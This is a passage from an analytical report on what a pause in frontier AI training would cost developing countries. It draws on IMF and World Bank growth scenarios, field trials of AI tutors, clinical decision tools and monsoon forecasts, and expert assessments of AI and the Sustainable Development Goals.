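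In the scenario with fast technical progress, a tenth of the occupations not yet exposed to AI become exposed each year, including manual work in farming and factories. More than half of workers in low- and middle-income countries would then have exposed jobs, compared with a quarter under moderate progress. In the scenario with fast adoption, AI use in these countries rises in a straight line towards the level of rich countries by 2055. The World Bank finds that fast progress would increase exposure fourfold, while fast adoption would increase use almost twentyfold.

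The comparison favours adoption partly because so few people in these countries use AI now. A share that starts at 3% can rise twentyfold, but one that starts at 15% reaches 100% before rising sevenfold. The researchers also chose the growth rates behind both scenarios, and neither scenario measures how much anyone gains. The productivity formula multiplies exposure by use, so a country needs both. The two also affect each other. For example, a farmer who speaks only Hausa may start using AI when models get better at Hausa, in which case a pause would slow adoption too.

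The scenarios do support a narrower conclusion, that developing countries have a great deal to gain from AI that already exists.

### Sub-Saharan Africa: 0.2% or 4%

The IMF paper *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI could add to Sub-Saharan Africa's output by combining measures of exposure and productivity for each country with different assumptions about adoption. At current levels of preparedness, AI would add just 0.2% over ten years. *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026), written by three of the same researchers, calls this "little more than a rounding error". With the right foundations, AI would add about 4% over the same period, or nearly half a percentage point of growth a year.

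The foundations are electricity, internet access, data systems and digital skills. AI would also have to spread beyond firms already online. Colleen Goko reported for Reuters that the region ranks lowest on the IMF's index of preparedness for AI. Nearly all of the possible gain, 3.8 of the 4 points, therefore depends on conditions in Africa rather than on stronger models.

The larger figure assumes that, while aid is falling, governments and companies will build in a decade what many of them have so far failed to build, so it is not a prediction. Even if they succeed, the region would gain about half of what the World Bank's most optimistic scenario implies for developing economies as a whole.

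### What a year's delay would cost

The IMF figure allows a rough estimate of the output lost to a pause. If the 4% builds up evenly over ten years, AI adds 0.4% to output in the first year, 0.8% in the second, and so on. A pause that delayed all of these gains by a year, including those from existing tools, would leave output about 0.4% lower each year until the full gain arrived a year late. In a country that produces $2,000 per person, that is about $8 per person a year.

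A frontier pause would delay only the part of the gain that depends on models that don't exist yet. If that part is half, a one-year pause costs 0.2% at each date. If it is a tenth, the pause costs 0.04%, or 80 cents per person a year.

| What happens | Output lost at each date | Total lost over ten years, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| All progress with AI, including adoption, stops for a year | 0.4% | 4% |
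| New models stop for a year; half of the gain depends on them | 0.2% | 2% |
| New models stop for a year; a tenth of the gain depends on them | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| AI continues, but power, networks and skills come a year late | 0.38% | 3.8% |
| AI continues, but preparedness never improves | 0.38% in year one, rising to 3.8% in year ten | 21% |

A year's delay in building power lines and training workers would cost almost as much as a year without any progress in AI. Never doing this work would cost about five times as much over the decade. A pause would be expensive for Africa mainly if it caused investors or donors to postpone the work.

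Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, so a delay would reduce output only slightly at first and by more in the years when adoption grows fastest. The total loss would be the same as if adoption rose evenly, because a one-year delay on either path loses one year of the final gain, which is 4% of a year's output, or about two weeks' production.

The table also assumes that new models would help as soon as they appear. With a three-year diffusion lag, a pause that began today would cause the region almost no loss until the fourth year. If AI kept raising growth after the first decade, the loss would continue beyond the years the table covers.

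### Warnings of divergence and hopes of 25% growth

United Nations agencies also expect gains from AI, but worry more about who will get them. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) estimated in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. It warned that unequal infrastructure, skills and government capacity could end a long period in which poorer countries caught up with richer ones. A pause would give governments more time to remove these obstacles to using AI before the next models arrive, but would not itself remove them.

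UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, projected in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. The report also found that 100 companies, mainly in the United States and China, fund 40% of the world's corporate research and development. The market forecast measures sales rather than the incomes of people who use AI. A pause would prevent some of these sales, and most of the lost revenue would have gone to the United States and China.

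Dario Amodei has suggested that AI could have a much larger effect, letting India's economy grow by 20 to 25% a year, which would double its size in less than four years. Existing AI tools could not produce such growth, so almost all of it would depend on stronger models.

If Amodei is right, waiting would be very expensive. Suppose India would otherwise grow by 7% a year. Each year's delay in reaching 20 to 25% growth would leave its output 11 to 14% lower at every later date while the fast growth lasted, roughly thirty times the loss in the African example. Amodei still wants to slow frontier AI development because he considers the danger greater than this loss.

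Reaching his figure would require more than intelligence, however. An economy that doubles in under four years needs roughly twice the housing, transport and electricity, and courts and land offices that can keep up. If such bottlenecks held India's growth to 10% a year, the same delay would cost it about 3% of output.

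## Field trials of AI tools in low- and middle-income countries

The growth forecasts are based mostly on experiments with office workers. Trials in classrooms, clinics and villages measure AI's effects in poorer countries more directly. In a randomised trial, researchers choose by lottery who gets a tool, then compare them with those who don't. A halt to training would not take away gains from models that already exist, so the age of the tool matters as well as the size of its effect when assessing what a pause would do.

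### English lessons with a chatbot in Edo State

In June and July 2024, 15-year-olds in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State, stayed after school to practise English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) held a lottery among 1,328 volunteers from nine public schools for places in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students in the sessions worked in pairs and started from prompts that told the chatbot to teach instead of handing out answers, while a teacher kept them on task. The other volunteers attended only their normal classes.

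The winners scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English (95% confidence interval roughly 0.10 to 0.37), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The headline gain of 0.31 is for the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the entire year, the gain was 0.21.

De Simone and colleagues equate these six-week gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. The equivalent is so large mostly because pupils normally learn little. The conversion implies that a usual school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 standard deviations.

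Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been alike. The effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this, although it fell by half when they left out the largest school. A bigger problem is that the losers got no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of a chatbot and up to 18 hours of supervised study. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains much, because human tutoring does little in large groups, but they couldn't check this because no group had a teacher without a chatbot.

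The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9. At these costs, the learning gains are good value for a school that already has computers and an internet connection, as all nine did. Power cuts and lost connections still interrupted the sessions. Pupils with better marks and from better-off homes gained more, and some of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before.

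De Simone and colleagues also describe trials in Ghana and Turkey. In Ghana, pupils who spent an hour a week with an AI mathematics tutor on a phone gained 0.36 standard deviations over pupils without one. In Turkey, a chatbot could harm learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, but it did better with prompts that guarded against this. The chatbot's effect depended greatly on how adults set it up, which they can improve without waiting for a new model.

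### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows suggestions on diagnosis and treatment. A red alert appears when the model classifies something in the notes as wrong or harmful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) explains that Penda redesigned the tool in January 2025 to step in at key decisions without tiring clinicians with too many alerts.

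OpenAI and Penda published the first results in July 2025, from a study of nearly 40,000 visits. AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Reviewers looked for these errors in the written records.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran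 from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no statistically significant effect, but a modest benefit remains possible.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the officers with AI and those without it were spread differently across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, for example, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and 90 saw one with it. In Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329.

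Agweyu and colleagues' central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The model cost four cents per patient. If the central estimate is right, Penda paid OpenAI about $8 for each failure avoided, which would be a low price. Spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents per patient, more than the model cost. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital stays and deaths.

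Officers with AI wrote better notes. The odds that experts rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher, with a similar result for treatment plans. But the tool made no clear difference to correct antibiotic use or to the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

Averages like these can miss rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She believes that without the tool, the child would have gone home. A child like this might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and so would not have counted as a treatment failure.

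### Better notes and better care

An experiment in Kano, in northern Nigeria, helps explain how notes can improve without patients getting healthier. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 community health workers in two private clinics, who saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was which. Because a software fault at first always put the unassisted plan before the revised one, the grades come only from the 491 visits after the fault was fixed.

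The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the model's advice, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them give better care. But the physicians found fault with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell from 38% to 36%, while the number of useless tests rose by more than a quarter. Workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia because of the advice, and only one of those tests found it.

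Academic doctors who read the notes of 59 selected patients were much more impressed than the physicians who had met them. By the academics' count, the share of plans with an error fell by 16 percentage points. Most of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care, although the researchers had told it to treat the condition as a low priority. The academics might have been less impressed if the model had followed that instruction more strictly. They may have understood the long-term risk better than the physicians, or the physicians may have expected these patients not to keep up the treatment.

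No patient in Kano received treatment based on the AI's advice, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of that advice on patients' health. But it gives a reason to discount the first Penda study, which also relied on reviewers who had never met the patients.

The largest gain was in a randomised trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, reported by LUMS, a university in Lahore. Physicians who used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those with conventional resources. A preprint of what appears to be the same trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, adds that all participants had first taken a course in using such models, so a clinic that installs the software without the course may see a smaller effect. Trained users can also trust a model too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic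 Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later Pakistani trial, from the summer of 2025, in which researchers gave some physicians wrong advice to see whether it would mislead them.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers to health workers' questions in Rwanda with those of local clinicians. The study collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. Five models and local doctors and nurses answered about 500 of them, and experts graded the answers. Every model scored higher than the clinicians. The best, Google's Gemini 2, beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. An answer from a model cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 from a doctor. But the experts seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, and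 the study didn't measure whether such answers made patients healthier. PATH's *Assessing the Potential Utility of Large Language Models* describes a follow-up in which a model analyses recorded conversations between health workers and patients, but that study is observational and also has no randomised comparison.

These researchers found smaller benefits the closer their measures came to patients' health. A government that expects today's tools to make up for a shortage of doctors should give more weight to the trials in Nairobi and Kano than to the test scores from Pakistan.

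### Business advice in Kenya

Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested a GPT-4 business mentor with 640 small-business owners in Kenya in 2023. Half could ask it for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. On average, the assistant made no difference to revenue and profit. It raised them by about 15% for owners who were already doing well and lowered them by about 8% for those who were doing badly.

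An AI mentor can suggest ten ideas, but the owner still has to pick the one that suits her shop and find the money for it. Stronger pupils also gained more in Edo State, but weaker pupils there still benefited.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

Indian farmers have to decide what to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Two projects have given them forecasts of its arrival. Only one was tested in a randomised trial, and it did not use the new AI models that the other used. Reports sometimes treat the two projects as a single success.

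J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes the trial, which covered 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India. Researchers gave households in 100 villages a forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany about 40 days before the rains. For comparison, households in another 100 villages got nothing, and those in the remaining 50 got insurance. The forecast was for an average year, which was good news for farmers who had expected late rain and bad news for those who had expected it early.

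Farmers who got good news from the forecast planted 21% more land, and those who got bad news planted 22% less. Estimated farm profits rose by $493 in the first group and fell by $341 in the second, but both figures are imprecise, partly because floods hit the area. Some farmers who got bad news seem to have put more effort into other businesses, so the fall in farm profits need not mean that the forecast did harm. Across all households that got the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7% and a general index of welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations.

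The forecast was very accurate in the year of the trial, so the trial could not measure how much a wrong forecast would harm farmers. In tests on the past 50 years, the forecast was right about 73% of the time, which means farmers would have planned for the wrong season in roughly one year in four.

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. Researchers had tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoons, according to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. They combined the best two, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. The blend, which produced probabilities, correctly predicted that the monsoon would stall for almost three weeks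 after an early start. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that they design forecasts around farmers' choices because farmers differ too much for a forecaster to tell them all what to do.

Nobody has yet measured how much this helped farmers. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing* reports that in call-centre surveys in two states, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting plans. Without a comparison group, we can't know how many would have changed them anyway. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-directs the forecasting initiative, estimates that each dollar the government spent probably earned farmers more than $100, but results from Telangana may not carry over to text messages. The Innovation Commission (2025), a University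 of Chicago body that reviews such programmes, mentions an earlier trial in Maharashtra in which text messages about weather and markets did not change what farmers did.

### What a halt today would take away

| Place and tool | Model | Available since | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edo State, English tutor | GPT-4 | March 2023 | English scores up 0.24 standard deviations |
| Kenya, business mentor | GPT-4 | March 2023 | No average effect |
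| Nairobi area, advice to clinical officers | GPT-4o | May 2024 | No significant change in treatment failure |
| Pakistan, help with diagnosis | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Score of 71% against 43% |
| Kano, advice to health workers | A language model | May 2025 at the latest | Little or no improvement, according to physicians on site |
| Rwanda, answers to health workers | Five models | 2023 to early 2025 | Better ratings than local clinicians |
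| Telangana, monsoon forecast | Potsdam Institute's forecast | About ten years | Welfare up 0.06 standard deviations |
| 13 Indian states, monsoon forecast | NeuralGCM and AIFS | 2024 and early 2025 | Effect on farmers not yet measured |

A halt to training in December 2026 would not remove any of the benefits in this table. Every model listed is at least a year and a half old, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Pupils in Edo State could keep practising English, probably with a better chatbot than the one in the trial. But companies retire old models, so Penda might have to move to a newer one and test its tool again.

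If access were limited, by contrast, Penda could lose its tool at once, because GPT-4o runs on an American company's servers. India's forecasts are safer, because the weather models behind them are open and can run on a desktop computer.

Good evidence also arrives slowly. Agweyu and colleagues published their results in June 2026, two years after GPT-4o came out. A health ministry that wants to know whether the newest models help patients will probably have to wait until 2028. Without a pause, companies will have replaced those models several times by then. During a pause, trials could catch up with the models people use.

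What a halt would postpone is the repair of the tools' weaknesses, at least where a stronger model is the cure.

Language seems to have been a small problem for the large models in Rwanda. Their ratings fell by only 0.15 points when they received health workers' questions in Kinyarwanda, although Meditron, an open medical model, produced nothing usable. Answers in Kinyarwanda also cost about a quarter more, because the models break its words into more pieces. Turning speech into text was harder. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, built its own program for this, and linguists corrected the results.

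A stronger model might help most with **reliability**. In Kano, only 53% of the model's suggestions would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's. To test whether poor notes were to blame, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's own description of each patient's symptoms. Its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that led away from the physician's plan. The problem therefore seems to lie at least partly in the model or its instructions. Researchers could test whether a 2026 model does better by running it on the saved notes, without enrolling new patients.

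At Penda, by contrast, experts rated 92% of the advice behind a sample of red alerts as safe and appropriate. Officers followed it completely in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Improving the advice further would have made little difference to patients whose clinicians ignored it.

Existing models cost so little to use that price is hardly a reason to wait for new ones. The chatbot in Edo State was free, and Penda's model cost four cents per patient. Such projects spend most of their money on people, equipment and preparation.

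Low-performing users might gain more from a model that detected their confusion and responded with better questions. But part of their disadvantage has nothing to do with AI. A pupil who has never used a keyboard needs practice, and a struggling shopkeeper may need a loan more than advice.

These weaknesses suggest that a short pause would do little harm to schools and clinics, since they have hardly begun to fix the problems that don't depend on the model. A long pause would do more harm, particularly in medicine, if stronger models turned out to give much better advice.

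### Beyond the reach of a trial

All these projects were small compared with a national school or health system, and effects usually shrink as programmes grow. In Edo State, teachers had three days of training, prepared lesson guides and a number to call for help. A ministry would struggle to offer as much to every school in Nigeria. Checking the AI's advice also becomes expensive at scale. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question every working day, having experts check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even if the experts were paid a tenth of what they earned in the study.

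The benefits of a tool can also change when everyone has it. One village that plants more cotton after a good forecast won't affect the price, but if millions of farmers do the same, the price may fall and buyers will get part of the gain. The Telangana trial was too small to detect this.

Long-run effects are just as uncertain. De Simone and colleagues project that a full year of tutoring could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, but they assume that each session would add as much as the last, which six weeks of data cannot establish. Agweyu and colleagues followed patients for only 14 days and warn that clinicians who rely on AI for years could lose some skill. If that happened, today's tools would become less valuable over time, and limiting access later would do more harm.

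### Research into diseases of poverty

The most important benefits may come from discoveries that nobody has made yet. If a new model is delayed, a clinic can keep using an older one, but it may have no substitute for a vaccine that hasn't been developed.

So far, the clearest contributions to fighting diseases of poverty come from specialised models. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Matthew Higgins's laboratory at Oxford combined AlphaFold's predictions with experimental measurements to work out the structure of the protein Pfs48/45, a vaccine target that malaria parasites need in order to reproduce inside mosquitoes. In Cape Town, the drug-discovery centre H3D and the non-profit Ersilia built models that help chemists choose which compounds to test against malaria and tuberculosis.

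Training such models takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier chatbot, so a pause that applied only above a high compute threshold would not affect this research. It would delay stronger general-purpose models, which might plan experiments or find promising targets in diseases that few scientists study. Amodei's hope that AI will soon cure most major diseases rests on this kind of progress, but it is uncertain how much of it would extend to malaria or tuberculosis.

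A pause could still lead to many deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. If stronger AI led to a vaccine that prevented a tenth of those deaths, a two-year delay would lead to about 120,000 more deaths. Even if a pause had only a one-in-ten chance of causing that delay, the expected toll would be 12,000 deaths. No tool in the trials above has yet been shown to save lives on that scale.

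A pause would cause this loss only if someone would otherwise have used the stronger model on malaria, whose patients can pay little for medicine, and if discovery were the slowest step, which it often isn't. A large trial of the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E began in 2024 with plans for up to 20,000 volunteers, and its researchers must wait for some of them to fall ill before they can tell whether the vaccine works. Scientists created the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, in 1987, but the World Health Organization didn't recommend it for wide use until 2021. Most of the time between went on testing, funding and approval.

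## Expert assessments of AI and the Sustainable Development Goals

Each field trial tested one tool in one place, but the United Nations has much broader hopes for AI. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that AI, used well, "could be the most powerful engine for development", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). Most of the 169 targets under the Sustainable Development Goals are due in 2030, so if he is right, a pause starting now looks badly timed. Hardly anyone has measured AI's effect on the goals as a whole, so the case for it rests mainly on expert judgement.

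### From safety to impact

"AI for good" means using AI for health, education, food, climate and other public aims. It is also the name of a summit started in 2017 by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. In July 2026 the summit and a sister forum drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries to Geneva, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Later that month AI for Good (2026) announced a new laboratory to help developing countries move beyond isolated pilot projects, which suggests that the agenda still had far to go after nine years.

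In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on safe AI for sustainable development, and another led by China on building AI capacity in developing countries. A third resolution, in August 2025, created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

Governments also hold a separate series of AI summits, which initially focused on the dangers of AI. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, in 2023. France held the AI Action Summit in 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. By March, 92 countries had signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). Only one of the declaration's seven themes is about secure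 and trusted AI. The others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills.

The summit's initiatives are largely voluntary. AI companies promised to study how people use their models and to test them in more languages, and they will report on their own progress. Okonji (2026) reports in *ITU Moves to Democratise Artificial Intelligence for Global Inclusivity* that delegates also showed growing interest in "edge AI", which runs on phones, sensors and local machines instead of in distant data centres. Most of this agenda concerns spreading the use of AI, so governments could pursue it during a halt to frontier training.

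### Counting the targets AI could help

*The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals* (Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to go through all 169 targets. Its ten authors acted as the experts, looking for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. For each goal, one or more of them searched the literature, a colleague who had not taken part in the search challenged the result, and they discussed it until they agreed.

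A single published study was enough to link AI to a target. The definition of AI was also broad, covering any software that could perceive, predict, decide, converse, reason or find patterns in data.

| Group of goals | Targets | AI could help | AI could hinder | Help, weighted by evidence | Hinder, weighted by evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 82 | 67 (82%) | 31 (38%) | 77% | 25% |
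| Economy | 60 | 42 (70%) | 20 (33%) | 55% | 23% |
| Environment | 27 | 25 (93%) | 8 (30%) | 85% | 12% |
| All | 169 | 134 (79%) | 59 (35%) | 71% | 23% |

The two counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets appear in both. On extreme poverty, for example, AI can find poor areas in satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications employers ask for.

For the weighted figures, Vinuesa and colleagues graded the evidence from 0.25 for pure theory or speculation to 1 for a study with strong data and generalisable results. Each link got the grade of its best study. The average works out at about 0.9 for the helpful links and 0.66 for the harmful ones. The difference may mean that AI does more good than harm, but Vinuesa and colleagues also suspect that researchers and companies prefer to publish good news, and that harm takes longer to show up.

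None of these numbers measures the size of an effect. A program that spots oil spills counts as helping the target on marine pollution, even if no one cleans them up. Many of the underlying studies took place in laboratories or tested prototypes, and only a handful dealt with countries that have little AI research of their own.

The gap between AI's possible and actual effects can be large, as the environmental goals show. They have the highest share of targets that AI could help, yet the *Sustainable Development Report 2026*, by the UN-sponsored research network SDSN, lists life below water and life on land among the goals furthest off track, with no progress since 2015.

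The study does not claim that a pause would put 134 targets at risk. A person can believe that AI could help with most of the goals and still support a pause in its development. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the study, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023.

### Later assessments

Palliyil, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, reviewed 131 studies of AI that individuals choose to use, such as learning apps and voice assistants. They scored each use's effect on a goal from −3 to +3, based on the study's description. The average was slightly positive, at 1.02, but it covers only about a third of the 342 uses because they found no information about impact for the other 221. None of the uses was directly linked to the goals on poverty, clean water or energy, although a review of AI in power companies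 or ministries might have found such links.

Observed data would be better evidence than expert scores. *AI and Sustainable Development Goals* (2025), a conference abstract, covers 73 countries from 1993 to 2019 and reports that AI had a significant effect on most of the goals, especially the social ones. Countries that adopt AI early also tend to be richer and better governed, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effects of wealth and governance. The data also end three years before ChatGPT was released.

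The newest assessment is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by the 40 experts the General Assembly appointed. It concludes that AI built for a specific task is already bringing measurable gains in health, education and farming, but that "access alone does not equal benefit". In India, for example, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from going blind because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. The report also credits AI advice in Kenya with better outcomes, but the randomised trial at Penda's clinics could not show this.

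That conclusion is about specific programs, which a pause with a high compute threshold would not affect.

### Would a pause endanger the 2030 goals?

Most of the goals are off track, with or without a pause. According to the United Nations' key messages for *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), the world is on track or making moderate progress on 36% of the 139 targets with trend data. Progress is too slow on 49%, and 15% are worse than in 2015. SDSN counts only the targets that the world will meet on time and arrives at 16%, according to the Daily Tribune's *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026).

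The UN says wars, slow economic growth, debt, climate change and falling aid are holding back the Sustainable Development Goals. Official aid fell by a record 23% in 2025, and the goals face a funding gap of $4 trillion a year. The UN does not list a lack of AI among the causes, though it does recommend using AI.

The UN found in 2025 that progress on 35% of the Sustainable Development Goal targets had stalled or reversed (Down To Earth, *UN SDG Report 2025 shows progress towards 35% targets stalled or reversing*, 2025). Tedesco (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, overstates that share, writing that progress on most targets stopped or reversed while AI use grew exponentially after 2015. This does not prove that AI is useless, because progress might have been even worse without it. Still, a decade of rapid progress in AI has not put the goals on track.

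A pause could make the world miss a target only if a better model would have allowed the world to meet it in time. If models take three years to come into wide use, a model has to be released by the end of 2027 to be widely used by the end of 2030. A pause that began in January 2027 would then prevent only one year's worth of new models from contributing to the 2030 goals, even if it lasted for five years. If models take one year to come into wide use, the pause could prevent three years' worth from contributing.

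**Child mortality.** The target is for every country to have at most 25 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* finds that 134 of 200 countries have reached it and expects six more to do so by 2030, while the other 60 need to move faster. About 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and the United Nations (2026) stresses that proven, low-cost measures and good care could prevent most such deaths. WHO's *Child mortality (under 5 years)* identifies the obstacles as weak health systems, poor access to services, poverty and population growth.

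Existing AI might help a nurse recognise a dangerous illness sooner, but the trials in Nairobi and Kano give little reason to expect a large effect by 2030. If a stronger model designed a new vaccine in 2027, the vaccine would almost certainly still be in testing in 2030. A pause would therefore change very little here before 2030, though it could lead to many deaths later.

Learning is the area where a pause seems most likely to do harm before the 2030 deadline. Chatbots can already teach, as they did for pupils in Edo State, and a school that uses one can switch to a better model within days. If a model due in 2028 were much better at helping weak pupils, a two-year pause would keep it from them until 2030.

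The loss from a pause would fall on schools that are already connected, and a quarter of the world's people are still offline. According to the United Nations panel, only about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and those who didn't most often cited a lack of knowledge and skills. Training teachers would probably do more for pupils by 2030 than another new model.

**Hunger.** Food insecurity affects 2.3 billion people, well above the 2015 level. Conflict, erratic weather and disrupted markets are among the main causes, and AI can help predict some of them. Monitoring systems that use AI already track food security in more than 90 countries. In 12 countries where early warnings triggered help before a crisis fully developed, the panel found signs that families ate more regular and varied meals. Much of this improvement surely came from the help itself, which was often cash, so more accurate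 warnings will do little for families if donors have no money left to respond.

About 92% of people have electricity. The remaining 8%, more than 600 million people, need a power line or a solar panel, and somebody to pay for it. Vinuesa and colleagues judged that AI could help with every energy target, for instance by matching demand for power to the hours when the sun shines. That helps a country run its grid but does not help a village without a connection. Planners can already use today's AI to find unserved villages on satellite images, and a stronger model seems unlikely to add much by 2030.

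Greenhouse gas emissions reached another record in 2025. Most of the technology for cutting them exists, but replacing power stations, vehicles and factories is slow, and so is getting governments to agree to it. AI can speed up research. The panel reports that automated laboratories produce data on new materials more than ten times as fast as before. But a battery material discovered in 2028 would still need a factory, so it would hardly affect emissions by 2030. A pause might even lower emissions slightly by reducing the electricity used for training, unless companies used the same chips to run existing models.

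A pause would still do harm, but most of it would come after the 2030 deadline. For example, people would die waiting for a treatment that arrived in 2036 instead of 2034.

### Aid cuts and the case for cheap tools

Some critics think AI for good does harm even when the tools work. Latif (2026), in *What the India AI summit taught us*, warns that it can give donors political cover for cutting aid: "donors retreat, a tech demo arrives and everyone pretends it balances out". She names no government that has done this, but the temptation is easy to understand. A pause wouldn't remove it, because donors could use existing chatbots as an excuse just as well as new ones.

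Companies have their own reasons to support the agenda. The New Delhi summit reportedly produced more than $200 billion in AI investment pledges and deals, and the head of the software company Salesforce co-chairs ITU's new AI for Good commission. A company that gives schools a free chatbot gains users, and a ministry that has trained all its teachers on that chatbot may find it hard to stop using it when the price goes up. Latif wants companies to treat poor countries as a serious market instead of a publicity project. That would at least give them a reason to keep a tool working after the launch.

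In *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (*Africa Is a Country*, 2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke criticise the idea that AI will let Africa leapfrog, or skip the usual stages of industrial development. They argue that this idea hides debt, dependence on foreign infrastructure and the question of who owns the technology. They also criticise accounts that describe AI in Africa only as extraction of data, minerals and cheap labour, because these can overlook how Africans negotiate over the technology and use it for their own ends.

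A related complaint is that AI draws attention away from roads, teachers and electricity. It probably diverts less money than this suggests, since a company that planned to build a data centre would not otherwise have paid for primary schools. Officials' time is scarcer. If a ministry has a dozen engineers and half of them are writing an AI strategy, fewer are left to plan the grid.

Latif also gives the best reply to the critics. She argues that cheap tools that run on existing phones and networks, such as India's monsoon forecasts by text message, become more valuable when budgets shrink. AI could also do some of the paperwork that aid requires. USAID, the former American aid agency, gave only 12% of its money directly to local organisations, partly because large contractors could better handle its reporting and audit rules. If software made such rules easier to meet, more aid money could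 go directly to local groups.

But the savings would have to be very large to make up for the cuts. After a 23% fall in funding, each remaining dollar has to achieve 30% more to keep services where they were. None of the clinical trials found an improvement in patients' health close to that size. Latif herself says that AI cannot replace aid and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to tell whether these tools improve results per dollar spent.

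Budget cuts can make a tool more or less valuable, depending on what they remove. A program that reads eye scans becomes more valuable when a hospital can no longer afford a specialist to read them. But if the cuts close the clinic that treats the patients, the program becomes less valuable, because identifying people who are going blind no longer leads to treatment.

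## How AI reaches poor countries: adoption, prices and open models

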